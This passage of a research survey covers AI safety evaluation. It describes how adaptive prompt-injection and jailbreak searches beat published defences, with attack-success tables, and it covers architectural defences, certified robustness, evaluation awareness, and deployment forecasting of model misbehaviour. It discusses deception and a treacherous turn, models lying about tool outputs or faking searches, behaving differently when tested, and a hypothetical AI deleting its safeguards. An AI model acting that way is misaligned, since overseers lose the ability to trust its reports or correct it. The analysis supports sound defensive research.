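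The researchers chose from four families of attack, picking whichever they thought most likely to work against each defence. One uses gradients, as the attacks on image programs did. Another trains a language model to attack, rewarding it for progress. A third keeps a pool of candidate attacks and has a language model produce variations on the promising ones. The fourth uses human attackers, more than 500 of whom entered an online contest with $20,000 in prizes.

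Nasr and colleagues achieved attack success rates above 90% against most of the defences, whereas most of the original papers had reported rates close to zero. The success rate against MetaSecAlign rose from 2% on a fixed test to 96%. The trained attacker succeeded 98% of the time against RPO, 100% against Circuit Breakers and in every case they tried against StruQ. With Data Sentinel in place, it could still make the model do a task other than the one the user had set, with over 80% accuracy, about the same as with no defence.

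The fullest comparison comes from AgentDojo, a set of simulated office and travel tasks for AI agents. Nasr and colleagues used 80 test cases and allowed their search program up to 800 queries on each. The table gives attack success rates for two of the four models in their comparison. "Fixed" is a standard injection that comes with AgentDojo, and "adaptive" is the search.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed | Gemini 2.5 Pro, adaptive | GPT-5 Mini, fixed | GPT-5 Mini, adaptive |
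|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

GPT-5 Mini stopped every fixed attack without any defence, yet the search succeeded against it in three cases out of four. A developer who added one of these defences and ran the fixed test would have recorded a perfect score, but could not have told from it whether the defence did anything, because the model scored the same without one.

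Some combinations of model and defence resisted better. The search succeeded in only about half of the cases when GPT-5 Mini had Spotlighting or PIGuard. Nasr and colleagues believe a larger budget would close much of the gap, but they did not test this. PIGuard also withstood attack for longer than the other filters on Gemini, but Gemini completed only 39% of its ordinary tasks with PIGuard, compared with 74% without it.

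The human contest shows how misleading a success rate per attempt can be. At most 0.3% of submissions worked against GPT-5 Mini with Prompt Sandwiching. But contestants and the search program both attempted 29 combinations of task, model and defence, and at least one contestant succeeded on every combination. The program succeeded on 69%, and the best individual who tried all 29 succeeded on 75%. A company with thousands of users should probably worry about what those users can do collectively, especially if they share what works.

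Nasr and colleagues checked the successful attacks by hand, because automated graders sometimes give high scores to attacks that only exploit the scoring. They also warn against using their figures to rank the 12 defences, since the benchmarks differ between defences.

### How much of the gap comes from adaptation

Comparing one standard injection with a search of up to 800 queries mixes two effects. The search adapts to the defence, but it may also produce newer and better attacks than the standard one. Testing with a newer list of attacks would reveal a weakness to better attacks in general, but only an adaptive test would reveal a weakness to attacks designed for the defence.

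*Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (Zhan, Fang and colleagues, 2025) provides some of the clearest evidence that adaptation itself matters. The researchers tested eight defences on 100 cases with agents based on two small models, Vicuna-7B and Llama3-8B. Without a defence, ordinary injections succeeded 56% of the time on Vicuna and 9% on Llama. Most of the defences lowered the rate on Vicuna, in one case to 12%. Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 50% of the time against every defence on every agent it was applied to. On Llama, they therefore succeeded more often against each defence than ordinary injections did with no defence.

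Zhan and colleagues also tested two of the defences with attacks that a program had optimised against the undefended agent. One defence rewords outside material before the agent reads it. On Llama, these attacks succeeded 8% of the time against the rewording, while attacks optimised against it succeeded 54% of the time. The other defence rejects text that looks like gibberish, and optimising against it raised the success rate from 22% to 61%. Both sets of attacks came from computer optimisation, so most of the difference probably comes from taking the defence into account. However, the experiment gave the attackers full access to the internals of the models and the defences, and it tested each defence alone.

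*Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) found that newer attacks often got past the defences of web agents, which use websites on a person's behalf, even before the attacks were adapted to those defences. The researchers made 360 web pages with innocent-looking pop-ups that lead to a harmful destination, and tried them on two kinds of agent, one with 10 defences and the other with 11. A program then revised each page for up to ten rounds, using feedback from the defence. The revised pages achieved the attacker's final aim, such as getting the agent to download a malicious file, in about 92% of runs on average.

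Most of the defences failed even on the unrevised pages, where attacks against them succeeded at least 87% of the time. Several had done far better on an older benchmark whose pop-ups state the malicious task openly, and some had cut the success rate there to close to zero. For these defences, the main fault of the older test was that its attacks were too obvious. Revising the attacks made a large difference to only a few other defences. SnapGuard, which looks for suspicious features in screenshots, let through 16% of the unrevised attacks and 81% of the revised ones on one kind of agent, and 24% and 78% on the other.

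The gap between fixed and adaptive attacks can also be smaller. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested seven existing defences against attackers who could see only the agent's behaviour. For the model Qwen3-4B, the success rate of the best attack on each defence averaged 21.7% with fixed attacks and 41.8% with adaptive ones. For a version of Llama, the gap was 11.5 percentage points. Even these figures may overstate the difference, because the researchers ran the fixed attacks on 420 cases and the adaptive ones on 40 cases they had selected as vulnerable.

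An obvious response is to train the defence on the attacks that beat it. When Zhang and colleagues retrained one detector on their own pages, the attack success rate fell from about 90% to zero. But the detector's false alarm rate on harmless pop-ups rose from about 1% to 39% with one kind of agent and 77% with the other. The zero success rate also appears to come from the unrevised pages, so it does not show how well the retrained detector would work against an attacker who adapts to it.

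He and colleagues found a related problem. They trained a model on attacks generated by another program, and it became better at resisting that kind of attack. But the success rate of one family of attacks that was not in the training data rose from 25.7% to 30.7%. The generated attacks had mostly been variations on two templates. The team then built a defence, RETA, that trains the model on more varied attacks and has it reason about whether each action serves the user's request. In their own tests, each of six adaptive attacks succeeded less than 10% of the time. This is a better first result than most earlier defences had, but most of the 13 defences that Tramèr and colleagues broke had also passed adaptive tests by their own developers.

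### Are the attackers realistic?

Developers can object that nobody attacks a real product like this. Nasr and colleagues assume an attacker who has a great deal of computing power and may know exactly how the defence works. They also gave their search program each filter's confidence score for whether it had found an attack. The pharmacy chain's customers see only the chatbot's replies, and the chain could close an account after 20 blocked messages, so a defence that fails only against a much better-equipped attacker may still be good enough for its website.

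Nasr and colleagues reply that they wanted to know whether a defence works, which is a separate question from how hard it is to break. Researchers in computer security have long assumed that the opponent knows the design and has ample resources, so that a defence does not pass a test merely because the tester was weak. Nasr and colleagues accept that a defence can be secure because breaking it would take too much computation, but only if it would take more than current technology can supply. They would not call a defence secure on these grounds if a cluster of ordinary processors could break it in a day.

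Their measurements are perhaps more persuasive than this principle. When the search beat a defended model, its first success took a median of 13 to 110 queries, depending on the model and the defence. These medians leave out cases where it never succeeded, so they make the search look somewhat more effective than it was. Still, 110 queries is not an unlimited budget, and Zhang and colleagues allowed only ten rounds per page.

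Not every attacker has to develop a new attack. Zhang and colleagues tested pages that had worked against one agent, unchanged, on two other agents with the same defences. The average success rates were between 84% and 95%. One person with time and equipment can therefore prepare an attack that many others use without understanding it, like the forum trick that defeats the pharmacy's filter.

The objection holds for modest claims. Nasr and colleagues agree that filters are useful against unsophisticated attackers. If the pharmacy claims only that casual misuse rarely works, a test with a recent list of attacks might be enough evidence. If it claims to withstand determined attackers, it should specify how many attempts they get and what they can see, and then test against a search at least that strong. Recording how much effort the best known attack requires would also be useful, because a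 later drop can serve as a warning.

### Defences outside the model

The defences that did best in these experiments do not depend on the model's judgement. In the experiment by Deep and colleagues, a short, ordinary program compared each reply with the chatbot's hidden instructions and blocked the reply if it contained any of their text. No leaks got through in three runs of 5,000 attacks each. An attacker may persuade the model to reveal a secret, but this does not change how the program compares text.

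The result of zero leaks is weaker than it looks because it follows largely from the design of the experiment. The researchers counted a leak only if a reply contained a secret, the chatbot's name or a run of the instructions word for word, which is close to what the filter checked. They acknowledge that if the model had revealed a secret in altered form, the filter would have passed the reply and they would not have counted it. Most of the researchers also work for a company that sells security testing for AI.

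A defence can fail even if it uses ordinary code. Deep and colleagues also tested a defence that screened incoming messages, partly with fixed rules and partly with a language model, and it failed in round 39. Screening messages is harder than checking replies for a few known secrets, because the filter has to catch every way of asking for them. The pharmacy could use the reply filter to protect a password, but not to protect customers from dangerous medical advice, because nobody can list all the sentences that would be dangerous.

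Prompt injection needs a different solution because a model receives its instructions and the material it reads as a single stream of text, and it may obey a command from either. Databases once had a similar weakness, which engineers fixed by sending commands and data separately. Narisetty and colleagues point out that this worked because database commands have a strict grammar, which ordinary language lacks. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) lists separating instructions from data inside a language model as an open research problem.

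Several groups have therefore put the separation outside the model. The best-known design is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025. It builds on an idea that *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) credits to the programmer Simon Willison. One model reads the user's request, plans the work and issues commands, but never reads outside material directly. Another model reads that material and can only return values, such as a date or a name. CaMeL labels each value with its origin and who may see it, and an ordinary program checks the labels before a command takes effect. If the pharmacy's chatbot worked this way, a hidden instruction in a leaflet could spoil the summary but could not add a step to the plan, such as emailing the customer's details to a stranger.

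Narisetty and colleagues report that CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and that no injection of the kind it covers succeeded. It used nearly three times as much text as the undefended agent. CaMeL is not designed to prevent harm that consists only of words, such as a misleading summary, and its designers demonstrated two side channels that could leak private information indirectly. When a request requires the agent to act on outside material, such as adding a meeting to a calendar if an email proposes one, CaMeL asks the user for approval, and a user who sees many such questions may stop reading them.

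*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) defines the guarantee for agents of this kind relative to a reference agent. An agent is secure if an injection can reveal no more about the user's data through it than through the reference agent. Designers sometimes loosen such guarantees to make a product usable. FIDES, a similar system, has an option to let short values such as yes or no pass a check because they can carry only a little influence. *The LLMbda Calculus* notes that FIDES was evaluated with this option off, so a company that switches it on would be using a configuration that the evaluation did not cover.

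Researchers have tried few adaptive attacks on designs of this kind. Nasr and colleagues did not test CaMeL because its plan does not depend on material the attacker controls, so most of their attacks would certainly have failed. They add that such designs suit only some tasks. Narisetty and colleagues criticise the field for relying on fixed benchmarks again. They tested Progent, which checks each of an agent's commands against a set of permissions. It reduced the success rate of a standard attack from 25.8% to 4.2%. An attack they designed specifically for Progent succeeded even less often, at 2.6%.

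This evidence is encouraging but limited. The agent used a small model, and the adaptive attack was probably weak, since it did worse than the standard one. Narisetty and colleagues suggest that the changes they made to deceive Progent also made the injection less convincing to the agent. Progent also reduced the share of tasks that the agent completed under the standard attack from 45% to 27%. The researchers' company is building its own products on the same approach.

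### Guarantees within a radius

For some kinds of attack on image classifiers, researchers can prove a limit on what any attacker could achieve, rather than searching for the best attack. A classifier is certifiably robust on a given picture if researchers can prove that no alteration below a certain size would change its answer. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, obtained such guarantees for large classifiers. Their method adds random noise to each of many copies of a picture, runs the classifier on them, and returns the most common answer.

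Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise. Suppose the classifier gives the most common answer with probability at least p₁ and each other answer with probability at most p₂. The final answer then stays the same for every alteration smaller than

R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)),

where Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. With σ = 0.25, p₁ = 97.7% and p₂ = 2.3%, the bracket is 2 − (−2) = 4 and R is 0.5. The size of an alteration is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixels, with brightness on a scale from 0 to 1. An alteration of size 0.5 could change one pixel by half its range or 1,000 pixels by about 4 levels out of 255.

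On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues' classifier gave the right answer with a guaranteed radius of 0.5 for 49% of test pictures. *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (2019) raised this to 56%. The guarantee holds within the radius regardless of the attacker's resources or knowledge of the defence.

The guarantee does not apply outside the radius, and Cohen and colleagues prove that p₁ and p₂ alone cannot justify a larger radius. Many harmless-looking changes exceed it. Brightening every pixel of a typical ImageNet picture by one level out of 255 is a change of size 1.5, three times the guaranteed radius, although nobody would notice it. Measuring size differently does not necessarily help. *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (2020) shows that when size means the largest change to any one pixel, the size this kind of method can guarantee shrinks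 as pictures gain more pixels.

The guarantee is that an answer is stable, but a stable answer can still be wrong. It applies to one picture at a time, so the 49% describes ImageNet's test pictures and could be lower for other kinds of photographs. And because the method estimates p₁ and p₂ from a sample of noisy copies, each certificate has a small chance of being false. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) describes an attack by Ghiasi and colleagues on certified defences. Such an attack can succeed without contradicting the mathematics, for example by altering a picture by more than the radius.

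It is hard to see what the radius would be for a chatbot. A guarantee that covered all messages within a few words of a tested one would not cover a forbidden request that a customer had completely reworded without changing its meaning. It would also require the chatbot to treat a safe question about a dose the same way as a dangerous one that differs by a single word.

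## Experiments on whether test results carry over to use and to the next model

A system can pass its tests, face no attackers, and still become unsafe when it gains new abilities. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), makes this argument in Arbital's *Context disaster*. A context disaster occurs when an AI system behaves well while weak or confined but does harm once it has more ability or options. If context disasters are common, tests of one model are poor evidence about the next.

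### Why good behaviour might not last

Yudkowsky compares the two situations to two barrels. Samples from one barrel support statistical conclusions about the rest of that barrel, but they are informative about another barrel only if the two are similar. He gives specific reasons to expect the two situations to differ, beyond the general point that the future can always differ from the past. That point alone doesn't lead anyone to expect the mass of the electron to change next year.

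The same goal can lead to good results when a system has few options and bad results when it has many. The system picks the option that best satisfies its goal. Among its early options, that one may leave people better off than if the system had never run, but a larger set may contain an option that satisfies the goal better and leaves people worse off. Suppose a supplier trained a pharmacy's chatbot to earn high ratings from customers. While the chatbot can only answer questions, it earns them by answering well. Once it can issue refunds, it could earn higher ratings by refunding everyone. Correcting the faults found in tests may not help, because a correction can block one bad option and leave others open.

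Another reason is deception. A system that understood people well enough might recognise that its developers would change its goal if they knew what it was, and might behave as they wished until they could no longer stop it. Yudkowsky calls this a treacherous turn. The philosopher John Danaher objected that rigorous testing in a confined setting should reveal whether an AI is dangerous. In the Alignment Forum's copy of the article, *context disaster*, Yudkowsky answers with the case of a business partner who may be a con man. Asking him for five-dollar bills the day before a billion-dollar deal doesn't show whether he is honest, because a con man would hand them over as readily as an honest partner. Evidence changes the odds between two hypotheses only if it is more probable under one than the other, and here it is about equally probable under both. Yudkowsky thinks monitoring the system's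 reasoning might give better evidence.

The argument about options would be weaker if developers could regularly predict how a model will use new abilities from how its predecessor behaved without them. The argument about deception applies only if a model can tell tests from real use and behaves differently because of it. Experiments on existing models can only partly test either argument, because each model is a modest step beyond the last and Yudkowsky is mainly concerned with systems that can outthink their developers.

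### Replaying old conversations with a new model

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tested a way to forecast how often a new OpenAI model would misbehave. They took real conversations between users and an earlier model, cut each one off after a randomly chosen user message, and had the new model write the next reply. Another language model checked the replies for known kinds of misbehaviour, and the share it flagged was the forecast. After the release, the researchers applied the same check to the new model's real conversations.

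The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. It left out business customers, conversations with attached files, and users who had not agreed to let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. Of the 20 categories of misbehaviour, 11 concern harmful content, such as extremism or support for a user's delusions. The other nine concern the model's own conduct, such as inventing facts or lying about what a tool returned.

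The researchers compared the simulation with two simpler forecasts. One assumed that the new model would misbehave as often as the old one. The other came from Challenging Prompts, an existing OpenAI test that uses real prompts on which earlier models had misbehaved and covers nine of the categories. Before GPT-5.4's release, the researchers registered three hypotheses: that the simulation would be more accurate than assuming no change, that it would be more accurate than Challenging Prompts, and that no new kind of misbehaviour would appear in more than about 0.003% of replies.

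The simulation was good at predicting the direction of larger changes. In 13 cases that Challenging Prompts also covered, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The simulation correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of them (92%), compared with seven (54%) for Challenging Prompts. The sample is small, and nine of the cases came from earlier releases analysed retrospectively.

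For GPT-5.4, the simulation did not beat the assumption of no change. It was more accurate in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. It beat Challenging Prompts (p = 0.047), but the researchers do not treat this as confirmation because they had corrected an error in that test's forecasts after seeing the real rates. They had also improved the simulation after GPT-5.4's release, though before looking at the outcomes. The forecasts they registered before the release were not significantly better than either alternative. The third prediction held, since an audit of the real conversations found no new kind of misbehaviour. This is reassuring only if the audit would have noticed any new behaviour that occurred at least ten times in the sample.

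The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as though it had searched. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. GPT-5.2's rate had been 11.0, so assuming no change from GPT-5.2 would have been off by a factor of only about three.

To find the cause of such errors, the researchers had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations. Most of the largest errors remained, so they came from differences between the simulated and real working conditions rather than from changes in what users wrote. If the simulation had reproduced the real conditions perfectly, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. Old conversations were therefore a fairly good guide to new ones, but a test environment that only resembled the real product could be badly misleading.

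### What the forecasts mean for precedent

These results partly support the argument from precedent. In many categories GPT-5.4 misbehaved about as often as GPT-5.2, and a forecast that simply assumed no change would have been as accurate on average as an elaborate simulation. Even old conversations with other models remained informative. Forecasts made by replaying public conversations from 2023 and 2024 were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent conversations.

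But the average hides large changes. The rate at which the model lied about tools rose from 65 to 207 per 100,000 replies between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The simulation predicted 198, while precedent always predicts no change. Precedent scored better on average largely because of one other category, invented facts, where the simulation predicted 127 and the real rate rose from 268 to 322. Without that category, the simulation would have scored better.

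The scoring method also favours precedent by giving most weight to common behaviours. This matters for safety because the extremism category barely affected the result, although its rate rose more than fivefold. The real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 11 of the 20 categories, and the simulation was more accurate than precedent in eight of those. Precedent was more accurate in six of the other nine. Precedent is therefore most accurate when rates have changed little, but its user cannot know in advance whether they have.

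Rates of misbehaviour often varied more during one model's time in service than between one model and the next, perhaps partly because OpenAI adjusted the standing instructions and other settings. The "previous rate" a company cites for its last model therefore depends on which weeks it chooses.

All four models served similar users in the same product, so the study hardly tests Yudkowsky's argument about new options. Williams and colleagues warn against treating it as evidence about sudden expansions in what a model can do. They also began studying agents, using 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. An unreleased model could do damage with real tools, so another model imitated the tools' responses, with access to the original code and records of past responses. When a third model was given a real session and a simulated one, it did no better than chance at picking the real one. This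 makes the simulation more realistic, but it cannot show what a model would do with a tool that no earlier model had.

Developers also use precedent to support more serious claims. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) gives experience with earlier models as one of four reasons for thinking that current models are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed. It also lists as a limitation that abilities and tendencies may change suddenly with scale. OpenAI's results give some support to inferences about common faults, but not about failures so rare that a million replayed conversations would probably miss them.

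### Measuring whether models recognise tests

A simple way to measure evaluation awareness is to show a model a transcript and ask whether it came from a test. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) did this with 12 models and 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. Each model answered up to five questions about each transcript, and the researchers chose the questions that worked best for that model. The score, AUROC, is the probability that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all did better than their predecessors.

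Li and colleagues treat these scores as an upper bound on unprompted recognition, because a model that cannot recognise a test when asked is unlikely to do so without being asked. This assumes that the models answer honestly, which nobody has checked. The scores also depend on which model wrote the transcripts. Every model they compared rated real conversations with one Claude model as the most lifelike, and differences between the writing models explained 11% of the variation in how test-like real transcripts seemed.

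This matters for OpenAI's simulation, which is meant not to look like a test. Williams and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 labelled as tests at least 98.9% of transcripts from each group of ordinary tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations. The rate for replayed conversations was close to that for real ones. However, GPT-5.2 had also written the earlier replies in those conversations, whereas a new model continuing its predecessor's conversation might notice a difference in style. Li and colleagues found that rewriting even the last nine messages of a conversation did not remove the traces of the original writer.

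Researchers can also look for signs of awareness in the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. GPT-5.2 mentioned being in a test in 1.2% to 26.8% of samples from two groups of alignment tests, compared with 0.018% of real conversations. But the absence of such mentions is weak evidence that a model has noticed nothing. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) examined six open models, whose internal activity anyone can inspect, and found a pattern of activity in each that distinguished test prompts from real ones with an AUROC above 0.7. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's outputs on a test of honesty showed no sign of awareness, and the pattern hardly predicted which outputs would show it. The pattern does not prove awareness, since the test prompts also differed from real ones in subject and style.

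### Whether recognition changes behaviour

Recognising a test matters for safety only if it changes what the model does. Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, studied this in 37 open models, and several of their results weaken this worry. The best model recognised tests with an AUROC of 0.71, below the 0.82 that people had achieved in earlier work. Much of this recognition seems to have depended on format. On prompts where an exam-like format was no longer correlated with being a test, the best score fell to 0.62, and some models that had done well before did no better than chance.

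They then gave 35 models 200 harmful requests with different introductions. On average, the models complied with 18.0% of the plain requests, 13.2% when the introduction said that a grader would assess the answer, and 12.2% when it said that the situation was real. The lower rate with a grader is consistent with models behaving better in tests, but models that behaved well only in tests should have complied more often when told that the situation was real.

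In another experiment, one Llama model became less safe when the researchers strengthened the pattern of internal activity associated with tests, and safer when they strengthened the pattern associated with real use. The share of harmful requests that succeeded changed by up to 7.5 percentage points. An ordinary test might therefore make such a model look more dangerous than it is, which is the opposite of the usual worry. As a possible explanation, Li and colleagues suggest that a model may misbehave in a simulation because it recognises that nothing real is at stake.

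Nayan and colleagues describe safety scores as optimistic upper bounds, but their results do not support this as a general rule. The models that were best at recognising tests were also the least affected by the introductions, and only 21 of 140 comparisons between a plain request and an altered one were statistically significant. But some effects were large. Calling the situation hypothetical raised one model's compliance by 30 percentage points.

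These models were mostly small, and the largest commercial ones may behave differently. Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator who declined to judge a leading model's alignment because its outputs so often mentioned that it was being tested. In OpenAI's study, monitors judged that test awareness affected GPT-5.2's decisions more often in alignment tests than in replayed conversations. The worry is therefore reasonable, but the direction of the error is uncertain, so a developer cannot correct for it by subtracting a safety margin from the score.

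### Tests that every model passes

A test can also stop being informative without any model recognising it as a test. Once every model passes, the test is saturated and cannot distinguish between them. On the extremism part of Challenging Prompts, all four OpenAI models had a failure rate of 0%, while the failure rate in actual use went from 0.1 per 100,000 replies with GPT-5 to 2.0, then 0.8, then 4.6 with GPT-5.4. The lowest figure must rest on very few incidents, but the test results alone gave no sign of any change.

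A test score can also improve far more than behaviour in real use. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the failure rate on test prompts about non-violent crime fell from 7.7% to zero, while the rate in real conversations fell only from 13.2 to 11.4 per 100,000. The rate forecast from the test was 0.7 per 100,000, about one-sixteenth of the actual rate. A small sample can produce a zero by chance, but prompts on which old models failed may also be a poor guide to where a new model will fail.

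In *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026), Anthropic acknowledges that when it calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means the model scored better on a set of tests someone built. If the predecessor already had a perfect score, the new model cannot do better, and an equal score is weak evidence that the two are equally safe. The EU's rule that a new model must not outscore its reference model has a related weakness, because if the reference model already answers every question correctly, any new model will meet that condition, however capable it is.

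Developers can write harder tests, but the new scores are not comparable with the old ones. To compare the models, they have to run the earlier model on the new test too, which is possible only if they have kept that model.

### Conversations that go wrong later

Many safety tests consist of single messages. According to Ryan, in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, Anthropic warns that people extract harmful information by escalating gradually, so a model that handles the first message well may respond badly by the fifth. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) reports that three open models nearly always responded safely to the first message, but the share of safe responses fell as low as 15% in longer conversations.

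*Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that Cisco, which sells security products, tested 15 commercial models with 30,090 single prompts and 1,456 longer conversations. The attack success rate rose from about 18% with single prompts to 73% in conversations for Gemini 3 Pro, and from a few per cent to nearly 25% for GPT-5.4. Some increase is unsurprising, since a conversation gives the attacker more attempts. But Amazon's three Nova models did better in conversations than with single prompts, and one of them had the lowest rate of all, about 8%. A developer therefore cannot work out a model's conversation score by adding a fixed amount to its single-prompt score. Turning on the reasoning mode of Grok 4.1 Fast roughly halved its rate of 88%, so a test in one mode is also poor evidence about the other.

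Single-message tests can give some indication of how models will rank in conversations. In *Raising the Bar for Chinese Adolescent LLM Safety* (2026), models' scores on single messages and on conversations had a rank correlation of 0.73. The model that ranked first on single messages came third in conversations, and the one that ranked sixth came first. A company could use such a test to discard the worst candidates, but it would be a poor way to choose between the best.

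Ordinary conversations can also deteriorate without an attacker. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) assembled 229 real conversations of two to five turns that opened harmlessly and had their first problem later, so a test of first messages would have missed them all. An average over turns can hide this decline. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) states that its model refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests, averaged over conversation turns and types of harm. That figure could come from a model that does equally well on every turn or from one that starts near 100% and gets steadily worse.

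### Systems that keep learning

All these results come from particular versions of a model, but some systems have no fixed version because they keep learning after release. The pharmacy's chatbot might keep notes on what customers liked, or the supplier might train it every night on the day's conversations. The testers would then have measured their four failures in 1,000 on a system that existed for one day.

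Further training can change the properties that testers measure. Heidari and colleagues examined Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published its intermediate versions. In the larger of two sizes, the share of outputs showing some sign of evaluation awareness rose from 0.9% after basic training to 3.4% after the next stage and 6.1% in the final version. These were large, deliberate stages of training, and a nightly update would presumably change much less. But small updates add up, and each may seem too minor to justify a new test.

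Learning can also affect the safeguards. *context disaster* describes an imaginary AI with code that suspends it whenever it has a dangerous thought. The code works throughout development, but a more advanced version of the AI later recognises the code as an obstacle to its goal and deletes it. A milder version of this can happen in a present-day chatbot without any planning by the chatbot. If customers rate refusals poorly and the chatbot learns from those ratings, it may gradually stop refusing.

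If each of the chain's shops had its own copy of the chatbot, the copies would learn from different customers and come to behave differently, so testing one would show only part of what the others might do. The supplier could collect what the copies learned each day, apply it to a frozen copy, and test that copy before customers use it. It could also let the chatbot remember customers' preferences but keep the filter and the chatbot's permissions outside the parts that learn. Both options give up some of the benefit of learning, but they leave the supplier with something fixed to test.

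### Which parts of an old evaluation survive an update

Since developers cannot repeat every test after every update, they have to decide which old results to rely on. *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) proposes a method for this called a projectibility audit, after the philosopher Nelson Goodman's work on which observations justify which predictions. Goodman noted that every emerald examined so far is green, but also "grue", a word he invented for things that are green if examined before a certain future date and blue otherwise. The two descriptions lead to different predictions about emeralds first examined from that date onward. Similarly, if a model refuses 1,000 harmful requests in plain English, the results fit both "refuses harmful requests" and "refuses harmful requests in plain English".

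In Reynolds's audit, an evaluator splits the argument into steps and describes both ends of each step under five headings: the system, the cases, the conditions, the outcome measured, and the period. If the two ends differ under any heading, the evaluator needs evidence that the difference does not matter. After an update, the evaluator revisits only the steps it affects. The evaluator can often keep the task definitions, rules for choosing cases, reference answers and scoring procedures, but needs new evidence for claims about a model's output if the model has changed materially.

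Reynolds illustrates this with an invented law firm whose AI assistant drafts memos for lawyers to check. In 200 requests about termination clauses, one final memo was defective, which gives an upper bound of 2.35% on the defect rate, under the firm's limit of 3%. In 200 requests about notice periods, 18 were defective. The firm can use the assistant for termination clauses but not for notice periods, and neither result covers a later model. But when the model changes, the firm already has its rules for selecting requests and its method of marking.

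For the pharmacy, the same reasoning would give roughly these answers:

| Part of the old evaluation | The supplier replaces the model | The chain opens in Portugal |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of a harmful request | Keep | Keep, after checking local rules |
| List of 1,000 requests | Keep, unless the new model trained on it | Add requests in Portuguese |
| Rules for marking answers | Keep | Keep, with markers who read Portuguese |
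| Four failures in 1,000 | Measure again | Keep for English, measure for Portuguese |
| No link to the prescription system | Check that there is still none | Check that there is still none |

Evidence about an unchanged part of a system can become misleading when another part changes. Suppose 10% of the law firm's drafts contain a defect, usually an invented citation, and the lawyers catch 90% of the defects. Then 1% of final memos are defective. A new model has defects in only 5% of drafts, but they are mostly missing cases, and the lawyers catch only 40% of those. Now 3% of final memos are defective, although the model makes fewer mistakes and the lawyers work as before. An evaluator who reused the 90% figure would have predicted 0.5%. Reynolds discusses this kind of failure, in which two sound results do not combine into a sound conclusion because one step's success depends on what happened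 in another.

Sellers of real legal research tools made a simpler mistake by inferring the reliability of the whole product from the quality of one part. They advertised their tools as free of invented material because the tools drew on trusted databases. Reynolds cites a study by Magesh and colleagues (2025) that found invented material in responses to more than 17% of queries for products from two leading companies.

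An evaluator needs more than the total score to reuse old results. Reynolds cites an experiment that added irrelevant text to test questions. Across 32 comparisons, the overall score typically changed by less than one percentage point because gains on some questions cancelled losses on others, but scores on individual questions moved by nearly seven points on average. If the pharmacy's supplier reports only that its new model scores the same as the old one, the pharmacy cannot tell whether the few remaining failures, which used to involve cough syrup, now involve opioids. If the supplier also does not say what it changed, the pharmacy cannot tell which steps of its argument to recheck. Reynolds would then advise the pharmacy to make a narrower claim or attach conditions to the use of the chatbot.

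## What has been seen in deployed AI systems

Laboratory experiments usually isolate one cause of failure, but after a release the model, its users and its attackers can all change at once. Most evidence about deployed systems comes from outsiders who test products anyone can buy, or from developers who report their own failures. This evidence is harder to interpret than an experiment, but it concerns the systems people rely on.

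### Four models under the same attacks

FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests the security of AI systems, tried the same 1,500 attacks on the leading models of four companies between late June and mid-July 2026. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) describes how the team built the attacks from 67 jailbreak techniques, collected mostly from research papers, code repositories and online forums. Some techniques reframe a request, while others disguise its text or add a follow-up message. A program combined the techniques at random into 1,000 attacks, and an experienced red-teamer put together the other 500. The team used the attacks with requests about cyberattacks and about chemical, biological, nuclear or radiological, and explosive weapons.

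An attack counted as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on at least 75% of the 72 requests in one of these five domains. To save money, the team first tried each attack on eight requests per domain and then on another 24, and dropped any that failed on more than half.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks in 500 expert attacks | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
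|---|---|---|---|
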